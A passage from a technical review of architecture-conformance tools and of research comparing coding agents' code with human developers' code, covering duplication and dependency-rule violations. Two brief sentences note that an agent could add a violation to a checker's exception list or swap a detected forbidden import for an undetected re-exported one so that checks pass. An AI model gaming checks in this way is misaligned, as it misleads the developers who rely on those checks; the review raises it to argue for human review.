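The shop is written in Python, so its team could use import-linter, a free tool that builds a graph of a program's imports and checks it against rules in a configuration file. The rule for the discount page would look like this.

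```ini
[importlinter]
root_packages =
    ui
    service
    storage

[importlinter:contract:pages]
name = Pages must not import storage directly
type = forbidden
source_modules =
    ui
forbidden_modules =
    storage
allow_indirect_imports = True
```

The last line turns off import-linter's default of following chains of imports. Otherwise, the tool would also report every page that uses `service`, because `service` imports `storage`. With this setting, it reports only `ui/discounts.py` and the line containing the forbidden import. The tool also has a built-in rule type for layers, but it only forbids lower layers from importing higher ones, so it would miss the discount page for the same reason the matrix does.

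ArchUnit does a similar job for Java and dependency-cruiser for JavaScript and TypeScript.

| | ArchUnit | import-linter | dependency-cruiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Language** | Java, in compiled form | Python | JavaScript and TypeScript |
| **Form of the rules** | Java code in unit tests | Configuration file | Configuration file |
| **What rules can express** | Dependencies, layers and cycles, as well as inheritance, annotations and naming | Forbidden imports, layers, and modules that must stay independent | Forbidden, allowed and required dependencies, cycles, and files that nothing uses |
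| **Where it runs** | In the test suite | On the command line or in automatic checks of a pull request | On the command line or in automatic checks of a pull request |
| **Existing violations** | Can record them and report only new ones | Can list them as exceptions | Can record them and report only new ones |

ArchUnit has the widest range because it inspects classes and methods as well as imports. Its rules run as ordinary tests, so a forbidden dependency makes the test suite fail. If a team has written its architectural rules as ArchUnit tests, a passing suite is therefore some evidence that the code follows the intended architecture.

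Required dependencies in dependency-cruiser can detect missing imports, which prohibitions can't. For example, a team could require every file that changes prices to import the audit module, and the tool would report an error for each file that doesn't.

All three tools can exempt old violations from their checks, which makes them practical for a system that has already eroded. However, an agent with permission to edit the configuration file can add a new violation to the exceptions, so a human should review changes to that file.

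### What static checkers miss

Static checkers can miss even dependencies that are visible in the code. In *The accuracy of dependency analysis in static architecture compliance checking*, Pruijt and colleagues (2017) tested ten tools on Java code that they had written to contain 34 types of dependency. On average, the tools reported 77% of the dependencies in this test code and 72% of those in a module of FreeMind, an open-source mind-mapping program. Results varied widely between tools, and ten types of dependency were hard to detect. Pruijt and colleagues checked how often these types occur in five open-source systems and concluded that the gaps in detection matter.

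The tools can miss a quarter of dependencies without missing a quarter of broken rules, because a file that breaks a boundary usually depends on the other side in several ways, such as an import, a declared variable and a call, and detecting one of them is enough to reveal the violation. But a tool that misses some dependencies will give a wrong count, and it won't notice a violation that consists only of a type it can't detect. The test covered Java tools from 2017 or earlier, so it is weak evidence of the accuracy of import-linter or dependency-cruiser.

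Python also lets a module import names that another module has itself imported, which can hide a forbidden dependency. If `service/pricing.py` imports `db` from `storage`, the discount page can write `from service.pricing import db` and query the database as before. The checker detects one import from `ui` to `service` and one from `service` to `storage`, both of which the rules allow.

Dynamic loading hides a dependency more thoroughly. A program can choose a module while it runs, for instance by reading the module's name from a settings file and passing it to Python's `import_module` function. The source code then contains no import statement that names the module.

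Shared data creates dependencies between parts that don't import each other. The discount page could connect to the database through a standard driver without importing `storage`. A rule that only `storage` may import the driver would catch this. But no import rule would detect the dependency if a separate newsletter program read the same product table. Moving prices into a new table would break the newsletter program, although the two programs share no code.

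Calls over a network have the same effect. If the shop's `storage` module became a separate service, a page could fetch data from it through a web address. An import checker would detect only that the page uses a library for web requests, because the address would be ordinary text.

Buckley and colleagues observed five developers, three of whom wanted the analysis to cover connections like these. One described a web service that starts a process in another company's workflow component, which later sends events back to the system. The developer knew the connection existed but did not see how the tool could capture it. Other tools record the messages between components while a system runs, so they need a working system and can show only the connections that occur during the recording.

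Some rules depend on what the code means, so even a complete list of dependencies would not show whether the code follows them. For example, the instruction file for coding agents in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, forbids a component from using another component's storage keys just to change that other component. Sharma (2026) points out in *ContextCov* that a checker would have to identify what counts as a storage key and which component owns it.

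These gaps matter more when an agent keeps editing until every check passes. A direct import triggers an error but importing a re-exported name doesn't, so the agent could replace a violation the check detects with one it misses.

### Deriving rules from text that teams already have

Architecture rules take time to write, and many design decisions exist only in instruction files, old discussions and design documents. Several recent projects use language models to turn this text into checks or to compare it directly with the code.

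Sharma's ContextCov starts from the context files that developers write for coding agents. It first splits a file into individual instructions and keeps the headings above each one, because "Use pytest" under "Backend" shouldn't apply to the whole project. A language model rewrites each instruction as a self-contained statement and sorts it by the kind of check it needs. A coding agent then writes the check. For a dependency rule, the check is a short Python program that searches the import graph. Rules about meaning, such as the one on storage keys, go to a language model that can only issue warnings.

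Sharma applied the system to 12 open-source Python projects and obtained 788 checks, of which 158 were architectural rules that a program could test. The checks reported 5,435 possible violations in the existing code. People examined a random sample of 384 and confirmed 82.8% of them. The sample included reports about both coding style and architecture, and the figure measures precision, not recall.

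The false reports are partly a design choice, because ContextCov reads ambiguous instructions strictly. For example, it treats "Use pnpm" as a ban on every competing package manager throughout the repository. Sharma argues that developers can correct a false alarm by making the instruction clearer, whereas missed violations accumulate unnoticed.

Sharma also let an agent work on 300 programming tasks in these projects. When the agent had only the instruction file, 67.0% of its final changes broke none of the checked rules. When ContextCov reported violations to the agent as it worked, the share rose to 88.3%. Feedback from a language model acting as a critic lowered the share to 50.3%. The agent also solved slightly more tasks with ContextCov than with only the file, 57.3% against 53.0%.

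Compliance probably improved, but it is hard to tell by how much. The same checks gave the agent feedback and scored the result, so an agent got credit even for satisfying a faulty check. The projects had no suitable instruction files for these older tasks, so a language model wrote them from contribution guides and configuration files. Instructions that developers write themselves may be vaguer and harder to compile.

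Another source for the intended architecture is the architectural decision record, a short document that states a design decision, its context and its consequences. Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, gave language models 980 records from 109 repositories. For each decision, a search retrieved the five pieces of code whose embeddings were closest to it. One model, Marco-o1, judged whether the code complied with the decision, did not comply, or did not provide enough evidence to tell. Three other models reviewed its answer.

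Su and colleagues checked 305 decisions by hand. The four models' accuracy ranged from 83% to 91%. The models' results for violations alone were more uneven.

| Model | Accuracy on all decisions | Precision for violations | Recall for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marco-o1 | 91% | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen3 | 90% | 86% | 92% |
| Mistral NeMo | 85% | 75% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 | 83% | 87% | 85% |

These are high figures for small models with 8 to 15 billion parameters, and current large models may well do better. The models did worst on deployment (how and where the software runs), which accounted for 39 of the 92 decisions that at least one model got wrong. Much of the information about deployment is outside the source code. Marco-o1 identified only 69% of the decisions that can't be checked from code alone, so it gave definite verdicts on many decisions without enough evidence.

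Su and colleagues use "violation" broadly. They told the models to answer "not compliant" when the retrieved code contained no trace of a decision, even if nothing contradicted it, and they treated decisions marked "proposed" as accepted. A plan that nobody has carried out yet could therefore count as a violation, as could a decision whose implementation was not among the five retrieved pieces of code. In terms of the reflexion model, the label covers both divergences and absences.

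Discussions between developers are a third source. Lucena, Alves and Brunet (2025), in *Language Models as Architectural Gatekeepers*, asked a language model to turn design rules into design tests, which check a program's structure as ArchUnit rules do. Of 30 generated tests, 29 compiled, 19 passed on the example code, and 23 checked what the rule required. Nine of the 15 flawed tests needed changes to at most four lines.

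Two of the tests passed although they checked something other than the rule. Such errors are the most troublesome, because a passing test suggests that the design is intact and gives developers no reason to look further. The model misread two of the 14 easiest rules and five of the 16 harder ones.

Lucena and colleagues had GPT-4o write all 30 rules in the style of developers' comments instead of taking them from real discussions. The rules concerned textbook design patterns in small Java projects. Real comments depend more on context that a model would have to find first, so the results show that translating rules is feasible but do not show whether extracting them from real discussions is.

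A language model can also try to reconstruct the whole architecture diagram. *Recovering Software Architecture Intent from Historical Work Items using Generative AI* (2026), an industry case study, had a model derive the planned architecture from old work items, which are a team's written task descriptions. Engineers can then compare the result with the code, but the recovered architecture followed the administrative structure of the task list. The model also drew a request and its response sometimes as one arrow and sometimes as several, so the number of absences (planned connections missing from the code) could change from one run to the next.

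A dependency that is rare in a codebase, or that developers keep removing, is probably unwelcome, so the code and its version history can reveal likely violations without any text. Ghimire and Damian cite a study by Maffort and colleagues that used these signs to find likely violations in three systems, with a precision of about 54% to 63%.

The percentages for these methods measure different things, so they don't show which is best. ContextCov and the design tests have a practical advantage over asking a model about every change, because they produce code that a developer can inspect once and that gives the same answer each time. If a rule was misread, anyone who opens the file can at least see the mistake.

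### Few teams write rules or fix violations

Conformance tools have existed for three decades, but teams seem to use them rarely. Melo, Santos and colleagues (2016) surveyed two groups for *Perceptions of 395 Developers on Software Architecture's Documentation and Conformance*. In the first group, 31 of 58 professionals said they did no conformance checking. Among the 337 GitHub users in the second, more than 85% agreed that developers rarely use conformance tools, and more than 70% agreed that when developers do check conformance, they usually do it without tools.

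Most respondents considered architecture documentation important but said it was usually out of date. They found the tools complicated and thought they required too much detail in specifications. One respondent said that everyone assumes the code follows the architecture until a violation causes a problem. The second group gave their opinions of common practice rather than reporting on their own work, and fewer than 8% of the people invited replied. The survey also predates coding agents, which have given developers a new reason to write down instructions.

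So far, those instructions contain few rules that a program can check. Ghimire and Damian cite a study that found architecture content in 68% of 2,303 context files, but their own search of 3,602 context files produced only 184 dependency rules for their analysis. A typical file describes where things are, which helps an agent navigate the code but doesn't forbid anything.

Finding violations doesn't ensure that anyone removes them. Buckley and colleagues interviewed their five participants again four to seven months after the modelling sessions. None had removed more than half of the violations, two had removed none, and they had no plans to deal with the rest. Only one had changed any code. More often, participants changed the drawing to allow what the code already did.

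Some of these changes were reasonable. One architect learned from the team that calls had to bypass the official interfaces because the system would otherwise be too slow. The intended architecture had therefore changed, and these calls were no longer violations. Another architect wanted to fix the code but could not get the resources, partly because the forbidden dependencies were so widespread. In both cases the number of violations falls without any change to the code, so they look the same to a researcher afterwards.

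The effect of a check seems to depend on its timing and the process around it. Buckley and colleagues cite a study at IBM in which developers received reports of violations every four or five months for two years and removed none of the violations. They also cite a company that made conformance checks a standard part of its work and required teams to act on the results, where the number of violations fell. That company built families of related products, so it probably had a stronger interest in a shared structure than most companies do.

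Checking each change as it arrives avoids much of the work of late repairs, because no other code depends on the forbidden import yet. Coding agents make this easier, since an agent can receive the error and correct the import before it opens a pull request. In Sharma's experiment, the agent that received such feedback left no violations of the checkable architectural rules in its final changes, at least by ContextCov's own count.

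## How to compare agents with human developers

To compare agents with human developers, researchers have to know who wrote each change. They should also compare similar changes, because agents and people often work on different tasks and projects and make changes of different sizes. Any of these differences can create or hide a gap in clones or rule violations, even if the measuring tools work perfectly.

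### Identifying agents' code

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace that coding agents leave:

- a bot account that appears as the author of a commit
- text in the commit message, such as a co-author line naming Claude
- a suffix on the developer's name, such as "(aider)"
- a configuration file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `.cursorrules`

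No single type of trace is enough to detect every agent. In data up to late 2025, searching by bot account and commit message text together found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but searching by bot account alone found only 3.3% of them. Another agent, Aider, left only four configuration files in an earlier snapshot, but its name suffix appeared on 25,215 commits.

An agent-assisted commit is one that carries a visible trace of an agent, but the trace does not show how much of the code the agent wrote. Khosravani and Mockus checked a sample by hand and confirmed 146 commits whose messages indicated an agent. People had written seven of these commits and credited an agent as co-author. A configuration file is weaker evidence because it shows only that someone set up an agent. About 64% of the projects with a Claude configuration file also had commits with a Claude signature.

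Missing traces are the bigger problem. Autocomplete leaves no trace, and neither does code that a developer pastes from a chatbot. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40% of projects with signs of agent use have no such signs in their commits. Some developers commit the agent's work themselves, and others turn off its signature. A squash merge, which combines all the commits of a pull request into one, can also erase the trace.

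The label "human" usually means that researchers found no sign of an agent. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, calls it "an inference by exclusion". The account name often doesn't reveal an agent, because Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the developer's own account.

Mislabeled changes make the two groups look more alike. Suppose 30% of agents' changes and 20% of people's changes contain a clone. If a quarter of the changes labeled human came from agents, the measured human rate would be 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 30% = 22.5%, and the gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to 7.5. A study that finds little difference may therefore have missed a larger one. Comparing agents' code with human code written before the first AI assistants would avoid this problem, but programming languages, tools and projects have changed since then, so the comparison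 would mix their effects with those of agents.

### The AIDev dataset

Many recent comparisons use *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 GitHub pull requests by five agents: Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The data end on August 1, 2025. A subset of 33,596 pull requests comes from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. Only this subset includes the changed code and the reviews, so it is the natural starting point for a study of clones or dependencies.

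Codex opened 65% of the pull requests in the subset and Claude Code only 1.4%, so an average over all agents mostly describes Codex. Claude Code's share greatly understates its activity because it mainly committed code directly. Khosravani and Mockus estimate that a search of pull requests misses 79% of the repositories where commits reveal Claude Code. Codex, by contrast, has 814,522 pull requests in the full dataset but left traces in only 843 commits.

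The dataset has less data on human developers than on agents. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) used 6,618 human pull requests that lacked detailed commit information, so the researchers had to download it from GitHub. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) kept human pull requests only from repositories that also had agents' pull requests, and only from the same seven months. Kraishan also capped the number per repository, which left 4,027 human pull requests from 810 repositories.

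Two studies that use AIDev may have different samples if they use different releases. The first release, described in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), had 456,535 pull requests, and projects needed 500 stars to be included in its popular subset, rather than the 100 needed later.

AIDev generally doesn't include the developer's instructions to the agent, so a researcher who finds a duplicate can't tell whether the developer had asked the agent to reuse existing code. The agents in the dataset also ran on models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and current agents may behave quite differently.

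### Tasks, reviewers and projects

Developers choose which tasks to give an agent. Khosravani and Mockus report that 43% of agents' pull requests in AIDev added features, compared with 29% of people's. A new feature usually needs new functions, which may duplicate existing ones, while a change to the documentation can't duplicate a function. Agents could therefore produce more clones per pull request just because they are given more features to build.

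The mix of tasks also varies between agents. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that, in AIDev's subset, features account for more than half of Claude Code's pull requests but only a third of Copilot's, which are more often bug fixes. The measured mix can differ even for the same agent, depending on where researchers search. Of the Devin contributions that Khosravani and Mockus could classify, features made up 45% of pull requests and 21% of direct commits.

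Comparing agents' features only with human developers' features helps, but such categories of work are broad. As Kraishan points out, people may give agents small, well-specified tasks and keep the vaguer ones for themselves.

Reviewers then decide which changes to accept. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with as many by people. In the Python projects it studied, the merge rate was 90% for Codex and 38% for Devin. If reviewers reject changes with obvious duplicates, the merged changes will contain less duplication than the agents' changes overall. Merged changes are enough to study what enters a codebase, but a study of how agents write code should also include the rejected ones.

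Review is often a weak filter, though. Russo found that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in AIDev's subset were merged within six minutes of being opened. Agents' pull requests were about three times as likely as people's to be merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment.

Some filtering also happens before a pull request is opened. Robbes and colleagues note that Codex favors private revision at this stage, whereas Copilot opens a draft pull request and revises it in public. Attempts discarded during Codex's private revision are therefore missing even from a sample that includes rejected pull requests.

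Projects that adopt agents tend to be younger and busier than those that don't. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 22% to 29% of active projects have adopted agents. The lower figure counts projects with visible traces of agents, and the higher one adds a rough allowance for projects that use agents without leaving traces. The paper also reports signs of agent configuration files in 26% of the youngest tenth of projects and 8% of the oldest tenth, and in 25% of the tenth with the most pull requests and 7% of the tenth with the fewest. Young, busy projects grow fast and might gain clones quickly even without agents.

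Comparing agents and people within the same repository controls for differences between projects. Russo's results suggest that these differences can be large. About two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests waited for a decision lay between repositories, after adjusting for the agent and for features of the change and the project. Waiting time doesn't measure code structure, but duplication may well depend on the project too, since a large codebase has more functions to duplicate.

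### Matching and difference-in-differences

Another approach is to follow whole projects before and after they adopt an agent. A simple before-and-after comparison attributes every change to the agent, including changes that would have happened anyway. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the controls, which are similar projects that did not adopt an agent. The following example uses invented figures for clone coverage.

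| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopters** | 8% | 11% | +3 points |
| **Matched controls** | 8% | 10% | +2 points |

The estimated effect is 3 − 2 = 1 percentage point. The controls do not have to start at the same level. If their coverage had risen from 6% to 8%, the estimate would still be one point, but comparing only the final levels would give three.

The method relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the agent, the adopters' coverage would on average have risen by as much as the controls' did. Nobody can test this directly, because the adopters can't be observed without their agents after adoption. If the adopters were about to expand quickly and would have reached 11% anyway, the true effect would be zero.

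Matching makes the assumption more plausible. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 806 projects that adopted Cursor. It estimated each project's probability of adopting Cursor, called the propensity score, from the project's age and past activity, including monthly activity over the previous six months. It then matched each adopter with three non-adopters that had similar scores and the same main programming language. Some non-adopters matched several adopters, so there were 1,380 controls. Matching can't balance differences that researchers are unable to measure, such as the developers' skill and their plans for the project.

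Researchers can also check whether the two groups were already diverging before adoption. He and colleagues examined months six through two before adoption, leaving out the last month because developers may try Cursor before they commit a configuration file. Larsen and Moghaddam ran a similar check in their study of Java projects, and neither team found a significant divergence. This check can't rule out the effect of another change that coincides with adoption. For example, a new maintainer might introduce an agent and reorganize the code in the same month.

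The estimated effect also depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or proportionally. Suppose the controls' coverage had risen from 4% to 5%. The adopters would have gained two percentage points more than the controls. Proportionally, though, the controls' coverage would have grown by a quarter, and the same growth would have taken the adopters from 8% to 10%, leaving an effect of one point. Both studies use logarithms and so compare proportional changes. If adopters and controls start at similar levels, the choice of scale makes little difference.

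Because projects adopt agents in different months, an older form of the method sometimes uses early adopters as controls for later ones, even though the agent has already affected the early adopters. Both studies avoid this by fitting a model to data from the controls and from the adopters before adoption. The model predicts how each adopter would have developed without the agent, and the estimated effect is the average difference between the actual and predicted values.

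Comparing agent adopters with matched controls measures the effect of visible adoption relative to ordinary current practice. The adopters may rarely use their agents, and the controls may use autocomplete, chatbots or agents that leave no trace. Larsen and Moghaddam found signs of AI tools in eight of their 90 matched controls.

### Units of analysis

Studies also differ in what they count, which limits the questions they can answer.

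| Unit | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| **Pull request** | Whether a proposed change adds a clone or breaks a rule, even if reviewers reject it | Work that agents commit directly, or how problems accumulate |
| **Commit** | The work of agents that rarely open pull requests | Whether a later commit in the same task removes the problem |
| **Repository-month** (the state of a project in one month) | Whether clones or violations accumulate in the whole project | Who wrote them |
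| **Sequence of tasks** (an agent repeatedly extends its own code) | How code develops when every agent gets the same tasks | How agents do in real projects, with colleagues and reviewers |

Comparing repository-months can miss the effects of agents, because agents often write only a small part of a project. Robbes and colleagues examined projects with signs of agent files, visible agent-assisted commits and at least ten commits since adoption. In 43% of them, agents had assisted with fewer than one commit in 20. Even if those commits contained twice as many clones as the others, the project's total would hardly change. But comparing repository-months also captures indirect effects that a study of single changes would miss, such as people copying an agent's code or having less time to clean up old code.

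Counting pull requests or commits gives much larger samples, but changes in the same repository tend to resemble each other. If clone rates varied between repositories as much as Russo's waiting times did, ten pull requests from one repository would provide about as much information about the average rate as two from different repositories. A study that treats all ten as independent will overstate the certainty of its results.

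A sequence of tasks gives researchers the most control, since they can assign the same work to every agent and check the code after each step. They could also give the tasks to human developers, but this would be slow and expensive.

### Larger changes have more chances to go wrong

Every new function is a chance to duplicate an old one, and every new import is a chance to break a dependency rule. If each function has a probability p of being a duplicate, independently of the others, the probability that a change with n functions contains at least one duplicate is

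1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the probability is about 5% for a change with five functions and 18% for one with 20. Two equally careful authors would therefore get different results if one made larger changes. Huang and colleagues' Max Redundancy Score has a similar problem, because the highest similarity in a pull request tends to rise with the number of new functions.

Agents' changes tend to be larger than people's. In Robbes and colleagues' data, the median agent-assisted commit added 31 lines and the median human commit 11. For pull requests, Kraishan found medians of 52 changed lines for people, 63 for Codex and 495 for Claude Code. This difference in size can make agents look worse in comparisons per pull request. Kraishan found at least one suspicious pattern, such as a password written into the code, in about 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests and 4.6% of people's, but the difference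 per line of added code was negligible.

A few very large changes can also dominate a total. In a sample of 790 commits by Claude Code, Robbes and colleagues found that the median commit added 70 lines and the mean was 3,743. In such a sample, the share of all added lines that are clones would depend mostly on a handful of commits, some of which may consist of generated files. Kraishan excluded changes with more than 5,000 added lines for this reason.

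Researchers can compare changes of similar size or count clones per line, but either adjustment for size can remove part of the effect they want to measure. An agent's change may be large because the agent rewrote functions it could have reused. Comparing total cloned lines for the same task would count this extra code, but public repositories rarely contain the same task done by both an agent and a person.

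## Whether agents duplicate existing functionality

Agents probably reuse existing functions less often than people do, but the evidence is limited. The most direct study covers one repository, and its measure partly reflects how many functions a change adds. Larger studies have conflicting results, mostly because they look for duplicates in different places.

### New functions that resemble old ones

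Huang and colleagues compared pull requests by agents and by people in the AIDev dataset. They measured duplication only in crewAI, a Python framework for building AI agents, because comparing every new function with every existing one takes a lot of computation. crewAI had more pull requests in AIDev than any other repository, and they analyzed 617 of them.

For each pull request, they collected the functions that the repository already had and those that the change added. A tool called PyRef filtered out functions that the author had only moved or renamed. An embedding model, CodeSage-Large, then turned each remaining function into a vector. The Max Redundancy Score of a pull request P is the highest similarity between any new function and any existing one:

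MRS(P) = max over f in F_new of [ max over g in F_base of cos(v(f), v(g)) ]

F_new is the set of new functions, F_base is the set of existing functions, and v(f) is the vector of function f. The web shop's pull request added two functions. Suppose the shop had only two functions before, and the model gave these similarities, which are invented for this example.

| New function | `format_price` | `order_total` | Best match |
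|---|---|---|---|
| `show_amount` | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| `discount_page` | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The pull request scores 0.82 and would score the same if `discount_page` resembled nothing. Huang and colleagues chose the maximum because one badly duplicated function is enough to cause trouble later.

The average score was 0.2867 for agents, 1.87 times the average of 0.1532 for people. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). The groups were similar at low scores, and agents scored higher in the range between 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary measures of size and complexity showed little difference between what agents and people added, so a team that tracked only those measures would have missed the gap.

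It is less clear what the gap means, because the score tends to rise with the number of new functions. If each new function's best match were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, a pull request with n new functions would have an expected score of n / (n + 1), or 0.50 for one function, 0.75 for three and 0.91 for ten. Agents could therefore score higher just by adding more functions per pull request, and Huang and colleagues did not adjust for this. The score also tends to rise with the number of existing functions, so later pull requests in a growing repository tend to score higher than earlier ones.

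The averages are also surprisingly low. In a repository with hundreds of functions, a new function will usually resemble at least one of them to some degree, so the typical best match should score well above 0.15. The most likely explanation is that many pull requests added no functions and scored zero, but Huang and colleagues do not explain how they scored such pull requests. If they counted them as zero, the average depends on both how often pull requests add functions and how closely those functions resemble existing code.

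This could account for the whole gap. Suppose every pull request that adds a function scores 0.6, whoever wrote it. If 48% of agents' pull requests and 26% of people's added a function, the averages would be close to the published ones. Those shares are invented, but a difference in that direction is plausible, since agents' pull requests in AIDev add features more often than people's do. Averages for only the pull requests that add functions would show whether this explains the gap.

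PyRef's errors matter too, because a moved function is almost identical to its old version. If PyRef misses one such move, the whole pull request scores close to 1. Huang and colleagues checked only ten samples by hand. Even if all ten were correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. Missed moves raise the score of whichever group moves more code, so they could create part of the gap or hide part of it.

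Huang and colleagues conclude that agents write more Type 4 clones, but they set no minimum score for counting a pair as a clone and do not report checking the high-scoring pairs manually. Many pairs that score between 0.3 and 0.8 may be functions that handle the same kind of data for different purposes.

Huang and colleagues also examined whether reviewers were more critical of agents' code. They used a language model to classify the emotions in review comments on 3,858 pull requests to Python projects. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while those on people's pull requests more often expressed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. Overall, reviewers were no more negative about agents' code. Huang and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less alert, so they miss duplicates.

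That suspicion is untested in this data. The emotion scores cover many projects but the redundancy scores cover only one, and nobody checked whether reviewers reacted differently to the most redundant pull requests. Reviewers may be calmer when writing to a bot instead of a colleague. A reviewer can also point out a duplicate in a neutral tone, and the emotion model, which was trained on general English, would not detect the complaint.

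### More repeated lines and fewer moved ones

The most widely quoted figures on duplication come from GitClear, which sells code-change analytics to development teams. In the first report of its series, Harding (2024), GitClear's chief executive, sorted changed lines into categories such as added, deleted and moved. A moved line is one that a developer cuts from one place and pastes into another file or function. Developers often move code to make it available to other parts of a system, so GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of reuse.

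GitClear's *AI Research Background* summarizes the 2025 edition. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) describes the 2026 edition, which GitClear produced with GitKraken, another maker of developer tools.

| Edition | Data | Duplicated code | Moved code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025** | 211 million changed lines | From 8% of changes in 2021 to 18% in 2025 | From 25% of changes in 2021 to under 10% in 2025 |
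| **2026** | 623 million changes, 2023 to 2026 | Up 81% | Down 70% |

The 2025 values in the first row are probably projections, because GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), the page that introduces the 2025 edition, gives the period as 2020 to 2024 and mentions projections for 2025. The size of the increase depends heavily on the measure. Duplicated lines slightly more than doubled as a share of changes, while GitClear's headline was a fourfold increase in cloning. LeadDev reported an eightfold increase during 2024 in blocks of five or more lines that repeat adjacent code.

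The 2026 edition also includes a measure more closely related to reuse. Functional connectivity, which tracks how often new commits call other functions, fell by 35%. New code that calls fewer functions may contain more of its own logic. However, Harding told LeadDev that duplication had not risen as much as before.

The fall in moved code is harder to interpret because moved code is measured as a share of all changed lines. The newsletter article *AI-Assisted Coding*, by flamehaven, gives the share as 21% in 2022 and under 4% in 2026. If developers moved as many lines as before but total changed lines doubled, the share would still drop from 21% to 10.5%. Faster code production could therefore explain part of the fall, but total changed lines would have to grow more than fivefold to explain all of it.

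GitClear's trend also combines code written by agents, by people, and by people using autocomplete. LeadDev reports that about a quarter of commits are AI-assisted. If all commits were the same size and duplication in the other three quarters stayed at its old rate, the rate in AI-assisted commits would have to be 4.2 times as high to raise the total by 81%, because 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4.24 = 1.81. The required rate would be lower if AI-assisted commits were larger than the others, and higher if they were smaller. But duplication may also have risen in commits with no trace of AI, either because people used AI without leaving a trace or for unrelated reasons. The base year is also a problem, because LeadDev calls the period before the increase "pre-AI" but the data start in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

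Another GitClear study shows how misleading such comparisons can be. In January 2026, GitClear reported that heavy AI users wrote four to ten times as much lasting code as developers who used no AI, and attributed much of the difference to which developers use AI most. It obtained the usage data directly from Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code. The same data could show whether a developer's code contains more duplicates in weeks of heavy AI use, which would be far more informative than a trend across all developers. The report also offered development teams the same analysis of their own work, so GitClear has a commercial interest in findings that make managers want to measure code quality.

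The trend is still worth taking seriously because the data behind it include private company code, which academic studies rarely reach. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of research on the quality of AI-written code, cites it alongside academic work. The trend supports the view that codebases are gaining repeated code, but it can't show how much of that code agents wrote.

### Less duplication in code credited to AI

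Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* that human code contained about twice as much duplication as code that developers had credited to AI. This is the opposite of what one would expect from GitClear's trend.

They searched GitHub for comments that name an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and worked out which function or file each comment described. In a manual check of 100 such files, 98 had been identified correctly. They then looked for up to two human-written files to compare with each AI-written one. The human-written files had to be in the same repository and language, and date from a stable period before the first sign of AI use. Where possible, these files also came from a nearby folder and were within 20% of the AI-written file's length. This left 7,471 AI-written files with at least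 one match.

Mao and colleagues measured duplication with jscpd, the token-matching tool.

| | AI-written files | Human-written files |
|---|---|---|
| **Duplicated lines** | 14.29% | 27.57% |
| **Lines duplicated across files** | 13.22% | 26.62% |
| **Clones per file** | 0.504 | 0.448 |

The AI-written files had slightly more clones than the human-written ones but far fewer duplicated lines. Since files in the two groups were similar in length, clones in the human-written files were probably about twice as long on average. This would be consistent with people copying whole blocks and AI tools repeating short passages.

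The number of human files could have distorted the comparison, because two human files from neighboring folders may resemble each other, while an AI-written file has no such counterpart. Mao and colleagues repeated the analysis with one human file for each AI-written file, and the human files still had more duplication across files.

Their concern that an extra human file could add duplication makes sense only if jscpd searched for clones within each group. In that case, if ChatGPT wrote a function that a person had already written elsewhere in the repository, the copy would not count, because the original was outside the AI group. The comparison therefore shows how much the AI-written files repeat each other, but gives little evidence about whether they repeat existing human code.

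The study also provides little evidence about agents. ChatGPT was by far the tool most often named in the comments, so most of the code probably came from chat conversations. In a chat, the developer usually decides what to ask for and where to put the answer, and may already have checked that no suitable function exists. Developers who credit ChatGPT in a comment may also be more careful than average.

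### Fifty projects before and after agents

*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared the code of each of 25 Java and 25 Python projects as it stood in 2021, 2024 and 2026. All the projects had existed since before 2021 and showed traces of agents by 2026. The study treats the three years as the eras before language models, with language models and with agents. It found no consistent increase in similarity.

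Marchezan and colleagues compared functions only within the same project, although their paper's title suggests a comparison between projects to see whether AI makes different programs more alike. This makes the study more relevant to duplication, but it doesn't show whether software in general is becoming more uniform.

For every function, they found the 20 functions with the most similar embeddings. They scored the resulting pairs with two embedding models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, trained further to recognize Type 4 clones, and with CodeBLEU*, a score based on shared tokens and syntax trees. Separately, they used SonarQube, a static analysis tool, to measure duplicated lines across each project. The table gives medians, with the similarity scores taken over all pairs of functions.

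| | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Java, CodeT5 similarity** | 0.535 | 0.472 | 0.506 |
| **Python, CodeT5 similarity** | 0.494 | 0.448 | 0.544 |
| **Java, CodeBLEU\* similarity** | 0.225 | 0.188 | 0.212 |
| **Python, CodeBLEU\* similarity** | 0.139 | 0.146 | 0.151 |
| **Java, duplicated lines** | 6.4% | 6.25% | 6.35% |
| **Python, duplicated lines** | 3.35% | 4.30% | 3.55% |

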